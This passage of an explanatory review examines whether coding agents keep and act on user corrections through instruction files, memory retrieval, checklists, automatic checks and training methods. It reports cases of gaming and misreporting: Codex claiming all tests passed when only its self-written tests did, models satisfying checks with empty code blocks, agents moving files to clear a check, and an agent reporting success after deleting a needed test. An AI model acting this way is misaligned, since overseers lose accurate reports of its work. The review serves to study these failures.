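Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether such files help agents complete real programming tasks. They ran four combinations of agent and model on each of 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. On average, agents solved about 2.4% more tasks with the developers' files than with none, and about 2% fewer with files that a model had generated. Neither difference was statistically significant. The generated files raised the cost by 23% and the developers' files by up to 19%, mainly because the agents ran more tests and read more of the project.

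The files did affect how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects that mention uv presumably also depend on it more, which may explain some of the difference. Project overviews, which are common in these files, did not help agents find the relevant code any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only specific requirements that the agent can't find in the project itself.

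Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with Claude Code and Codex, each running its maker's own models. Claude Code solved 55.6% of its tasks with the project's file and 53.3% without it, while Codex solved 56.9% with it and 58.8% without. With at most 17 tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference, so it adds little on its own. A more useful result came from a project whose file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt with that warning and 3.7 times without it, though this also rests on only a few tasks.

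Both studies judged agents by whether the final code passed its tests. Deleting a leftover `search_test.py` wouldn't change whether those tests pass, so these results are weak evidence on whether the programmer should save her correction in a file. The changes in tool use are more relevant, and suggest that a file naming a concrete action can change an agent's habits. The access–compliance gap, which is about how consistently an agent obeys a rule it has already loaded, is a separate problem.

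### How a memory system can lose a correction

An instruction file that grows with every complaint eventually becomes too long to load in full. Memory systems avoid this problem by storing many notes and loading only those that seem relevant. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, describes a cycle in which software writes, organises, retrieves, uses and eventually revises what it has saved. Six steps have to go right for a correction to reach a later task.

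| Step | How it can fail for the rule about temporary files |
|---|---|
| Decide to save | The agent treats the complaint as a request about two files and saves nothing |
| Write | The note says "deleted `date_test.py` after the date bug" and contains no rule |
| Store | The software files the note under one project, and the next task belongs to another |
| Retrieve | A search for notes about search boxes finds nothing about dates |
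| Insert | The software leaves the note out to save space, or buries it among many others |
| Apply | The model has the rule in its context and still finishes without deleting anything |

If each of the six steps worked 90% of the time when the earlier ones had, the correction would take effect about 53% of the time (0.9^6). These figures are only illustrative, and some steps are much less reliable. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, agents saved none of their 36 successful fixes without being asked.

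Retrieval deserves a closer look because it can fail even when the note is good. The software usually converts each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the new request, and then compares the two lists, **a** and **b**, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

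The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line adjusts for their lengths. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, measuring how much a text concerns dates, searching and tidying up. The note "after fixing the date bug, delete the test script" might be (0.8, 0, 0.6). A request to correct the dates on invoices would be (1, 0, 0), which has a similarity of 0.8 to the note. A request for a search box would be (0, 1, 0), which has a similarity of 0. The agent is equally likely to leave a test script behind in both jobs, but the software retrieves the note only for the invoice request.

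Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such tidy meanings, and they would show some similarity between any two programming tasks. But a request describes what the user wants built, while many corrections concern how the agent should work, so the two may share little vocabulary or subject matter. This argument is based on how similarity search works, not on measurements of how often it fails. It suggests that a user could wrongly think the agent had learned a correction because the next job happened to resemble the last one.

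In the security experiment, the agents' notes were in the instruction file, so the agents didn't have to search for them, but the notes still helped little on tasks from a different family. Retrieving the notes would have added another step that could fail.

AutoRefine tries to improve the search by having the model rewrite each request as three extra queries, one of which asks about likely pitfalls. That query could find the programmer's complaint when a search for "search box" would not. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared a version of AutoRefine with a simpler store of lessons. Its version of AutoRefine did worse in six of nine settings, but it also stored and deleted lessons differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the queries.

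For a rule about how to work, it is safer to skip the search and load the rule every time. The software could also search again just before the agent reports that it has finished, since leftover files matter then whatever the task was.

### Meeting the same task again

Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, found that keeping all the lessons from 101 failures as text notes took about 410,000 tokens, more than the 262,144 that their model could accept at once. Their method, Self-Direction, instead stores each lesson in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that software can attach to the model or remove.

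After a failed attempt, the model reviews what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of a better procedure. The software trains an adapter on these examples, and the whole process takes about eight minutes on one powerful chip. When the agent later fails a task, the software attaches the adapter from the earlier task with the most similar description and lets the agent try again.

To see whether the lessons last, the researchers took 185 tasks that an agent had failed and presented each one three more times. Each time, the agent could make two full attempts, with or without the adapters.

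| | Solved the first time | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Without lessons | 42 of 185 (22.7%) | 18 of 185 (9.7%) |
| With lessons | 52 of 185 (28.1%) | 35 of 185 (18.9%) |

The adapters nearly doubled the number of tasks that the agent solved consistently. Without the adapters, most first successes were partly luck, and the agent repeated fewer than half of those successes through the third encounter. With the adapters, it repeated about two thirds. But it still failed at least one encounter on more than four fifths of the tasks, even though the tasks never changed. The programmer's test is harder, because her next request will be for something new.

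Kansal and colleagues found some transfer to new tasks. They trained 28 adapters on failures in the easier part of the GAIA test and used them on 86 harder questions. The agent answered nine more questions correctly, raising its score from 40.7% to 51.2%. A second attempt without a lesson would have raised it only to 43%.

However, the right lesson has to be matched to the right task. The complete method recovered 27.7% of the agent's initial failures on GAIA, compared with 18.1% for a text file of accumulated lessons. When the researchers deliberately attached the least relevant adapter, the rate fell to 9.6%, worse than trying again without one. Part of the advantage over the text file may come from extra tries, because 7 of the 28 recoveries came on a final attempt with no adapter.

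Whenever the agent failed in these tests, an automatic checker reported the failure to it. Outside a benchmark, that information often has to come from a user's complaint.

### When memory preserves the mistake

Suppose the agent misunderstands the programmer and saves the rule "delete every file whose name ends in `_test.py`". The project also contains permanent tests with such names. The agent deletes one of them and reports success, so the job looks successful in its record. The programmer finds the faulty rule and removes it. If the software then extracts lessons from the records of recent jobs, it may save the same rule again.

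Wang and colleagues call this cycle error reproduction. A faulty lesson shapes what the agent does, and the record of those actions leads to a new lesson with the same fault. Their direct evidence covers only the first half of the cycle. They gave an agent 30 tasks in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, with correct procedural rules, deliberately wrong rules, or no rules. It completed 40% of the tasks with correct rules, 23% with none and 20% with wrong ones. Correct rules therefore helped considerably, while the agent completed about one fewer task with wrong rules than with none.

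Their evidence for the second half is only a correlation. They flagged lessons that accompanied lower success rates, and in most settings, new lessons drawn from work that used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged too. But an agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly for hard tasks. Both the old lesson and the new one would then look harmful even if neither had caused a failure.

Wang and colleagues propose keeping records of past tasks and their outcomes, but not the lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the software retrieves records of similar tasks. If past results suggest that guidance will help, the software writes it from those records and deletes it after the task. The table shows average success across three models and three sets of simulated tasks.

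| What the agent keeps between tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Written lessons | 49.0% |
| Lessons and records | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory did better on average than none, despite the paper's title. Storing the guidance instead of deleting it lowered success in all four settings the researchers tested. Success fell from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama 4 Scout on household tasks, but only from 96.0% to 92.7% for a stronger model. Poor lessons could lower success just by accumulating, whether or not they lead to more poor lessons.

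Vetting lessons before saving them had mixed results. In a simulated online shop, the success rate of an agent with stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 vetted each new lesson. But adding vetted lessons to the system with temporary guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Records of past jobs can also spread errors. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) warns that when an agent stores a faulty run, the error can affect later tasks that use that run as an example. In one test, researchers added errors to the starting memory of AgentDriver, a driving agent, and its performance dropped within 500 runs even though the agent stored nothing new.

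These experiments concern lessons that an agent worked out for itself. A user's correction states the rule directly, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from old jobs. It makes sense to keep the user's rule permanently, in her own words where possible, and to treat the agent's own conclusions as provisional.

Ding and colleagues find that research on agent memory has focused on saving and retrieving information, and much less on repairing or removing it. If the programmer finds a wrong note, she should delete it, restore any files the agent removed because of it, and look for later notes that repeat it. She should also write the correct rule in its place, because the old records still show an agent deleting tests and reporting success.

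## Checklists, scoped rules and automatic checks

Suppose the programmer's instruction file now contains a clear rule about temporary files, and the software loads it at the start of every session. The agent can still finish the search box and leave `search_test.py` in the folder. *TellOnce* calls this the access–compliance gap, the difference between having a past correction available and acting on it.

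The checklists and checks that people often suggest for this problem take four forms, which leave very different amounts of work to the model.

| Arrangement | Example | What the agent's model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A list it reads | The instruction file says to delete temporary files before finishing | Recall the item at the right moment, recognise that it applies and act on it |
| A list it must answer | The closing message needs an entry for every file the agent created, with a reason to keep it | Answer truthfully and act on the answers |
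| A check by a second model | Another model looks for leftovers and reports them | Fix what the second model reports, if the report is right |
| A check by ordinary code | A script compares the folder before and after, and holds back the closing message | Respond to the error message |

### How often agents follow rules they already have

The diagnostic in *TellOnce* measures the gap using one person's real complaints. The researchers found 142 cases where they could pair a correction with behaviour that broke it, in 32 very long coding-agent transcripts from about two months of daily use. One complaint, slightly paraphrased, is almost the same as the programmer's: "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping."

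They turned 19 of these cases into new tasks, removed the user's preference from each request, and wrote 29 checks to test whether the agent still followed it. The stored memories and the system's rule library came only from the other 123 cases. Six models then attempted the tasks under five conditions.

| What the models received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
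| All 29 of the user's rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with a stated scope and criteria, plus checks during the task | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules made no difference. Six models and 29 checks give 174 results, so one percentage point is about two results. The last condition gained about 28 results over the one before it, but it used more precise rules and also added software checks, so the gain can't be credited to either change alone. The absolute figures reflect what one user cares about.

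In many of the remaining failures, the agent acknowledged the correction, retrieved the right note or repeated the rule in its plan, and then delivered work that broke the rule. In others, it recognised the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a much larger test. The researchers collected the written contributor rules of 12 open-source projects and ran each of four models on 500 bug fixes in two agent frameworks. They told the agents where to find the rules and to read them first, but the agents tried to do so in only 28.9% of runs and broke 43.1% of the rules that applied.

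The researchers then put all of a project's rules in one local file. The agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, but compliance rose by only 8.75 percentage points, and the agents still broke about a third of the rules. Compliance with rules about recording changes rose from about 62% to 89%, but compliance with rules about the use of AI, such as disclosing it, rose only from about 18% to 29%. The share of bugs fixed hardly changed, so a developer who checked only whether the code worked would not have noticed the difference in compliance.

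### Longer lists of rules

A user who adds a rule after every complaint soon has a long list. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Aliabadi, 2026) describes a personal repository that three agent tools edited daily. Its main rule file grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. Aliabadi then capped the file's length, and new rules went into other files. After six weeks, the total rule text had tripled.

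Longer lists are harder to follow in full, partly because the probabilities of following each rule multiply, as they do over the steps of a long task. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all of ten independent rules about 60% of the time and all of twenty about 36% of the time. In the tests by Dang and colleagues, an average of 22.6 project rules applied to each run.

In addition, the chance of following each rule falls as the list grows. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, had 15 models write short texts under one to twelve constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter, and scored every constraint with code. The average success rate per constraint was close to

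72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

which gives 72% for one constraint and about 41% for eight. Models met all eight constraints only 5.7% of the time. (That is far more than 0.41 to the eighth power, partly because a few strong models did much better than the rest.) The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% chance of complete success at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

Many of these constraints are harder than deleting a file, and some models scored badly partly because they ran out of room to answer. Models can handle more rules when each one is simple. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored an earlier test in which models wrote reports that had to include certain keywords. All 24 model configurations complied 92–100% of the time with ten keywords, but 7–69% of the time with 500.

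Vasileva found that a model's failures on different constraints were nearly independent, but she had filtered out combinations that no text could satisfy. At twelve constraints, the filter rejected about 98% of candidate combinations. A user's own list isn't filtered this way, so its rules can conflict. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions, and by obeying the one that asked for JSON, a structured data format, it broke four of the others.

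Conflicting rules can also make an agent worse at its main task. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without a rules file. Codex passed 99.0% of hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' results barely changed. On these tasks, a rule to do exactly what the task asks conflicted with a rule to add idempotency keys, which let a program recognise a repeated request. The other agents gave priority to the task. The hidden tests reflect the researcher's view of which rule should take priority, so Codex's lower score doesn't show that its code was worse in every sense, but the conflict clearly changed what it built.

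Better prompting helps only a little. Vasileva found that having three models write a plan first didn't reliably help them handle more constraints. A second pass to correct the text, or five separate tries, typically let a model handle one or two more. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, got similarly modest gains from revising a finished answer, at most seven percentage points with two instructions and four with ten.

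Removing rules that are no longer necessary may help more. Aliabadi replayed five past failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without their fixes, three times each. The agent completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the old failure never appeared, even without the fix. Only one of those three replays both removed a written rule and reached the situation the rule was for, which weakens the evidence. But the 30 runs cost about $3.55 in total, so users can afford to test whether a rule still has any effect after a model upgrade.

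### Making the model answer each item

A model can skip a line in an instruction file without leaving any sign of it, unless the software requires an answer to each item. Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025), in *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, tested this kind of requirement on a customer-service agent. Before the agent replied, GPT-4o had to fill in a form for each of the company's rules, stating, for example, whether the rule's condition held, whether the agent had already done what the rule required, and whether it should do it again.

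Across 87 scenarios, each run five times, the agent succeeded in 81.5% of runs with no written reasoning, 86.1% with free-form reasoning and 90.2% with the forms.

Many of the scenarios that only the forms solved concerned rules that the agent had already followed once. For instance, an agent taking a pizza order should mention a two-for-one offer once but avoid recommending pineapple for the whole conversation. The programmer's rule applies again at the end of every task, but an agent that has already cleaned up once might treat it as done. A form addresses that mistake directly if the agent has to answer "does this apply again now?"

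The advantage over free reasoning was only four points, and Karov and colleagues were testing their own product. Their worked examples showed completed forms in one condition but only final answers in the other two. GPT-4o is also an old model now. The forms used more tokens than free reasoning when the agent was writing a message (596 on average, compared with 330) but fewer when it was only choosing which rules applied (289, compared with 405).

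The wording of the items matters too. According to *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a useful item covers one thing, is necessary, and can be verified directly from the instruction and the response. "Is the project tidy?" is too vague to verify. A request to list and justify every new file is much better, because the programmer can compare the answer with the folder. The model can't skip the question, but it could still falsely claim that it created only `search.js`.

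People can also use checklists to improve their prompts. In *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026), outputs from prompts improved with a checklist scored an average of 7.50 out of 8, higher than outputs from raw prompts or from prompts that had the model ask clarifying questions first. Improving a prompt this way helps when the request is vague, but not when the model ignores a clear request.

### Turning a complaint into a check

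The system that *TellOnce* proposes builds checks from ordinary complaints, without changing the model's weights. It uses a separate model for most of the work:

1. It looks for a lasting correction in each message from the user. "Be detailed this time" applies only to the current task, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes a rule.
2. It works out the behaviour the user wants, where the rule applies and any exceptions, and it must support each change with the user's exact words. It then compares the result with the existing rules, so that it can revise an old rule instead of adding a contradictory one.
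3. It chooses how to use the rule. Simple rules can get a check in code, and rules that need interpretation get a check by a model. A clear rule without a reliable check remains as written guidance, and an ambiguous one stays inactive.
4. It tests each proposed check on three to nine invented cases. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. The check becomes active only if those labels match the expected ones and the check itself gives the right result every time.

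In later tasks, the software gives the agent the relevant rules and can run checks before the agent acts, after it changes a file, and before it sends its final reply. The software can refuse an action or request a revision, up to three times per user message in the main experiments. The agent can appeal once if it has evidence that a verdict is wrong.

The programmer's complaint might produce this specification:

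| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | Before reporting that a task is finished, remove files and stop processes that exist only to test the work |
| Scope | All of her coding tasks, in every project |
| Stage | Just before the closing message |
| Evidence | Her request, plus the files and running processes before and after the task |
| Pass condition | Every new file or process is something she asked for or the project needs |
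| Violation | `search_test.py` is new, nothing in the website uses it and she didn't ask for it |
| Exceptions | Logs she asked for and permanent tests that belong to the project |
| Not applicable | The task created no files and started no processes |
| Unknown | The software has no record of the folder from before the task |

She should say whether the rule applies to every project, which her original complaint didn't do. Projects can have opposite rules. In the collection by Dang and colleagues, Django requires an issue number in the message that describes a change, and Flask forbids one.

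The "unknown" result prevents the system from treating missing evidence as success. If the software never recorded the original folder, it can't determine whether `search_test.py` is new, so it should report "unknown" instead of passing the work.

Code can do part of this check by subtracting one list from another:

unexplained files = files after − files before − files she named in her request

After the search-box task, the result might be `search.js` and `search_test.py`. The code can't determine which of the two files the website needs. The programmer could make the rule easier to check by requiring the agent to put all temporary files in a folder called `scratch`, which must be empty at the end. But that check would miss a script the agent left elsewhere. TellOnce's own code checks cover only three simple types of rule, such as a word limit, so a model would check this rule instead.

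### Results on later tasks

The main experiment in *TellOnce* tested whether corrections carry over to new tasks. Three simulated users, each with a hidden list of preferences, corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had stored and gave the agents new tasks with no further corrections. Some of the tasks came from ClawArena, where agents answer questions and edit files in a workspace that changes over time, and the others involved planning group travel.

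Each cell below shows the share of questions on which the agent broke at least one preference, followed by its task score. PGMem, another memory system, followed preferences best among the competitors.

| Model and task | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8% / 77.4 | 73.6% / 77.0 | 34.7% / 77.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0% / 77.8 | 81.5% / 77.5 | 39.2% / 78.5 |
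| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8% / 74.0 | 88.1% / 67.7 | 68.8% / 72.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel | 56.5% / 57.5 | 36.5% / 55.6 | 13.6% / 56.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel | 56.2% / 93.3 | 15.6% / 91.4 | 12.6% / 91.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel | 37.8% / 53.7 | 32.7% / 48.0 | 14.5% / 53.4 |

Violations fell in every row, and task scores stayed roughly the same. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the travel tasks, the three-point advantage over PGMem is small compared with the differences between simulated users.

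The checks account for only part of the improvement. Luna broke a preference on 49.8% of the ClawArena questions when it received the learned rules only as plain text, and on 34.7% with the full system. The other two models improved by about 16 points in the same comparison. On the travel tasks, the full system was only 0.7–2.7 points better than plain text, so well-written, relevant rules had already produced most of the improvement there.

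A separate experiment used feedback about the work itself, such as an error in the agent's solution. After learning from 60 coding tasks, the agents' first attempts at new tasks scored 38.2 instead of 36.4 with Luna and 38.6 instead of 37.0 with Sol. Lessons about solving problems evidently carried over much less than preferences about behavior did.

The gains may be smaller with real users. When the researchers compared their method of simulating users with records of five real people, it was good at predicting when a person would object but identified the preference behind the objection only 67% of the time. The system also makes extra model calls to learn, select and check rules, and the researchers didn't give the competing methods the same amount of computation. GPT-6 Luna both ran the checks and later scored the violations, so a faulty answer that it fails to recognize could pass both.

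The rule library will also become harder to search as it grows. In a separate test, the system selected 93.3% of the relevant rules when the library held 47 rules, but only 80.0% when it held 497.

### Checks by a second model and by code

Many coding agents let users attach their own programs, called hooks, to fixed points in the agent's loop. *YUL* (2026) explains that a hook can block a tool call before it runs. The model then receives the hook's message instead of the tool's result and can try again. The hook runs whether or not the model remembers the rule.

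Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, compared code checks with criticism from a second model. The paper's system converts an instruction file into checks, most of them in code. If the file forbids the command `npm run compile`, for example, a small program intercepts the command and returns the rule and an alternative. GPT-5.2 tried to fix 300 real software bugs with the same rules in its context throughout, and it had up to five rounds of correction with either kind of feedback.

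| Feedback on the agent's work | Final work with no violations | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Criticism by Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The 88.3% overstates how well the checks work, because the same checks gave the feedback and scored the result, so the agent had in effect seen the test. The number of bugs fixed is a fairer measure, and it suggests that strict checks at least didn't make the agent worse at fixing bugs.

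The 50.3% for the second model is doubtful. It corresponds to 151 of 300 pieces of work, with an average of 1.01 violations each, and Sharma reports the same two numbers for the critic's verdicts on that work. The paper may have mixed up the two measurements. The bug-fixing results don't depend on this figure, and the critic made no real difference to them.

Aliabadi's replays also compared automatic checks with written rules, on a very small scale. One old failure was adding a new workflow file and leaving the wrong count in the documentation. Without a check, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this in all three runs. With a check that blocked the change and gave the true count, it corrected the numbers in both of the runs it completed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overestimated how long work would take in two of three runs, both with and without a written rule against exaggerated time estimates.

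Automatic checks make errors of their own because code does exactly what its author wrote. One of Aliabadi's hooks searched for dangerous commands and blocked a harmless edit that only quoted one. It also missed `git reset --hard`, which discards unsaved changes, when extra options came between `git` and `reset`. People reviewed a sample of the violations found by Sharma's checks and judged about one in six to be a false alarm. A false alarm can be worse than a missed violation if the agent responds by deleting a file the user wanted.

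### Rules that code cannot judge

Many corrections concern things a program cannot inspect. TellOnce tried to build checks for 31 clearly stated rules. Software could not reliably judge 19 of them from what it could observe, and only 8 of the other 12 got a check that passed every test case. Dang and colleagues extracted 1,759 rules from project documentation, and 989 of them concerned something a program could inspect. They wrote checks for 823, but 64% of those checks only approximate the rule.

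For a rule such as "Explain the important tradeoffs when you recommend an option", a program can look for a heading called "Tradeoffs", but it can't tell whether the tradeoffs listed there are the important ones. A second model can try to judge this. In a small test with six rules, the model-based checker in TellOnce classified 45 of 48 outputs correctly, but those were short, well-defined cases. A second model may also share the first one's mistakes about what matters.

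When a check only approximates a rule, a model can pass the check without doing what the rule is for. One of Vasileva's constraints required a text to contain blocks of computer code. In 82.4% of the texts that passed, including all of those from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the blocks were empty. Similarly, in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Codex reported that all tests passed in 11 of 36 steps with the rules file. The tests it had added itself did pass, but its work failed more than half of the hidden tests.

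The programmer's agent could pass a check on the project folder by moving `search_test.py` to another folder, or by adding a pointless reference to it so that the website appears to use it. The agent could do this without any intent to deceive, because the error message is the latest text in the context and moving the file is one way to clear it.

She can make this less likely by wording the message around the purpose ("delete test scripts you no longer need; don't move them") and by having the software record every file the agent creates, wherever it is. The software can then list the new files, and a second model can pick out the obvious leftovers. The agent should ask her before deleting any doubtful file.

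## Training a correction into the model

A saved rule or an automatic check doesn't change the agent's model. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, could make the model respond better to mistakes and complaints in general. It could also train the model to follow the programmer's own rule about temporary files, so that the agent cleans them up without a note.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, describes records with three parts: a request, a critique of the first answer, and the revised answer. If developers keep the critique in the model's input during training, the model learns to turn a critique into a better answer. If they leave it out, as early studies did, the model learns to give the revised answer straight away.

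### Training with planted mistakes

In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues planted wrong answers in the context of ten models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven small open models. In one version, the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. In the other, the conversation shows the model giving the same wrong answer one or more times while the user repeats the question. In both versions, nobody tells the model that anything is wrong.

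On 43 spatial-reasoning problems, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 45.6% to 17.9% when the user suggested a wrong answer, and to 16.6% when the error was instead planted in two earlier replies presented as the model's own. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 41.3% and 38.1%, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell less, from 84.6% to 68.6% with the user's error and 79.3% with the planted replies.

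Planted text affected the models even when it wasn't wrong. After a correct but unusual program had appeared five times as Claude's own reply, Claude used that approach, which it had never used before, in all 50 attempts at three of five coding problems. On controversial questions, models reversed their usual position in 28% of replies when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when the user asserted it.

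The researchers tested the effect of repetition on three of the small models. The scores below are averages over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | No planted error | One planted reply | Five planted replies | User's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 15.7% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 49.3% | 50.0% |

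One planted mistake lowered a model's score by 10–42% of its original value, and five lowered it by 24–62%. The planted option was a wrong answer chosen at random, so the model may not have been inclined to give it. But after ten planted replies, at least 75% of the small models' wrong answers to graduate-level science questions were the planted option.

To reduce this effect, Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning, the method that improved small models' play in the button-pressing games. They kept the ordinary reward, which the model earns when its final answer matches the answer key, but added wrong suggestions and wrong earlier replies to the context. They trained models on one test of science questions and one of questions about what people think and feel, and also evaluated them on other tests.

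The next table compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same material. Each figure is the average accuracy on three tests with errors planted in the context.

| Model and type of test | Own planted replies: ordinary training | With planted errors | User's wrong suggestion: ordinary training | With planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, logical | 39.5% | 42.8% | 12.7% | 45.4% |
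| Qwen 2.5 3B, social | 46.3% | 62.7% | 27.7% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, logical | 28.8% | 46.4% | 29.9% | 44.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, social | 24.8% | 62.8% | 22.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, logical | 58.6% | 58.4% | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, social | 47.3% | 65.2% | 40.4% | 61.0% |

Nam and colleagues report average improvements of 43% for the model's own planted replies and 60% for the user's suggestions. These gains are relative to ordinary training, which sometimes lowered scores. When the user made a wrong suggestion, Qwen 2.5's score on the science questions fell from 71.6% before training to 14.4% after ordinary training, and this low baseline inflates the 60% average. Qwen3 4B, the strongest of the three models, did not improve on the logical tests.

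Some of the improvement could also come from a shortcut. If the planted answer is always wrong, a model can learn to avoid any answer already in the context. On the graduate-level science questions, Gemma scored 13.6% with nothing planted before training, and 33.8% with three planted replies after training. A model that ruled out the planted answer and guessed among the other three options would average 33.3%. The match could be a coincidence, and 13.6% is so far below chance that the untrained model may have had trouble with the answer format. But the reported tests of the trained models contain no correct suggestions, so they can't show whether the models would still accept a valid correction. The training against contextual drag did make a model worse at using correct drafts.

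The planted errors also differ from a model's own. The training helped much less when the models had up to three attempts at a question and their own earlier answers stayed in the context. After three attempts, Qwen3 4B scored 54.0% on the graduate-level questions with or without the training. Nam and colleagues explain that the training keeps misleading text from disrupting an ability the model already has, but doesn't teach it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

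### Rewarding a better second attempt

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) worked on training models to correct their own mistakes. They started from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems on its first try but only 41.4% after reconsidering.

The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning, which shows a model examples of good output and makes that output more likely. The examples were wrong solutions followed by right ones. At best, the model's second attempts were 1.8 percentage points better than its first. When the researchers added examples in which a right answer stayed right, one version of the trained model stopped changing wrong answers to right ones or right answers to wrong ones.

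They identified two causes. The examples contained mistakes the model had made before training, and learning to fix those didn't help it fix the mistakes it made afterwards. The model could also do well on the training problems by giving its best answer on the first attempt and not changing it on the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts had this second problem too.

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards for a correct second attempt while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to the original model's. This teaches it to produce second attempts that differ from the first. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second gets an extra term:

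bonus = α × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α is 2, fixing a wrong answer adds 2 to the reward, making a right answer wrong subtracts 2, and an attempt that leaves correctness unchanged gets no bonus.

Under this rule, a model could earn more by making a mistake on purpose, because being right both times earns 1 + 1 = 2 in total, while being wrong and then right earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. That doesn't seem to have happened in mathematics, where first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%.

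The second attempt reached 64.4%. Self-correction improved mostly because the model turned fewer right answers into wrong ones. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On programming problems, where Gemini 1.0 Pro was the starting model, fixing wrong answers mattered more, and the gain between attempts rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points.

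Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with voting. Taking a majority vote among 32 separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4%, while using the same number of responses for 16 solutions and one revision of each raised it by 10.5%. So once this model had learned to revise, revising solutions helped more than generating additional ones. The researchers trained it for only one round of revision.

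In these tests, nobody told the model what was wrong with its answers, but later work has added that information during training. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a judge scores the model's answer and writes feedback, and the model answers again with the feedback in its context. Training rewards good answers both before and after feedback. The model therefore practises using a correction and also learns to give the better answer without one, which were the two aims at the start of this section.

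### Corrections in the pretraining text

Corrections can also be included much earlier, in the text the model first learns from. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Physics of Language Models*, using school mathematics problems written by a program. Each solution works out one quantity at a time, and the usual mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on. The researchers inserted these false starts into the training solutions, each followed by a marker that cancelled it.

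Inserting false starts into the training data at a rate of 50% raised accuracy on the hardest problems in one set from 78% to 94%. The model trained with false starts had seen fewer problems than the one trained without them, because both had trained on the same amount of text. Training on false starts also didn't teach models to make the mistakes. A model trained at a rate of 20% cancelled a step fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

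The internal state of a model trained only on correct solutions already contained some information about its errors. From that state, a simple classifier could usually determine whether a quantity was ready to calculate, and it detected about 60% of the model's mistakes. But when software used this signal to make the model rewrite the bad step, accuracy on the hardest problems in a similar set rose only from 78% to 80%.

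Light fine-tuning on false starts after ordinary pretraining didn't help much either. Fine-tuning all the weights on enough examples did help, but Ye and colleagues consider that close to more pretraining. They conclude that developers should put corrections into the pretraining text.

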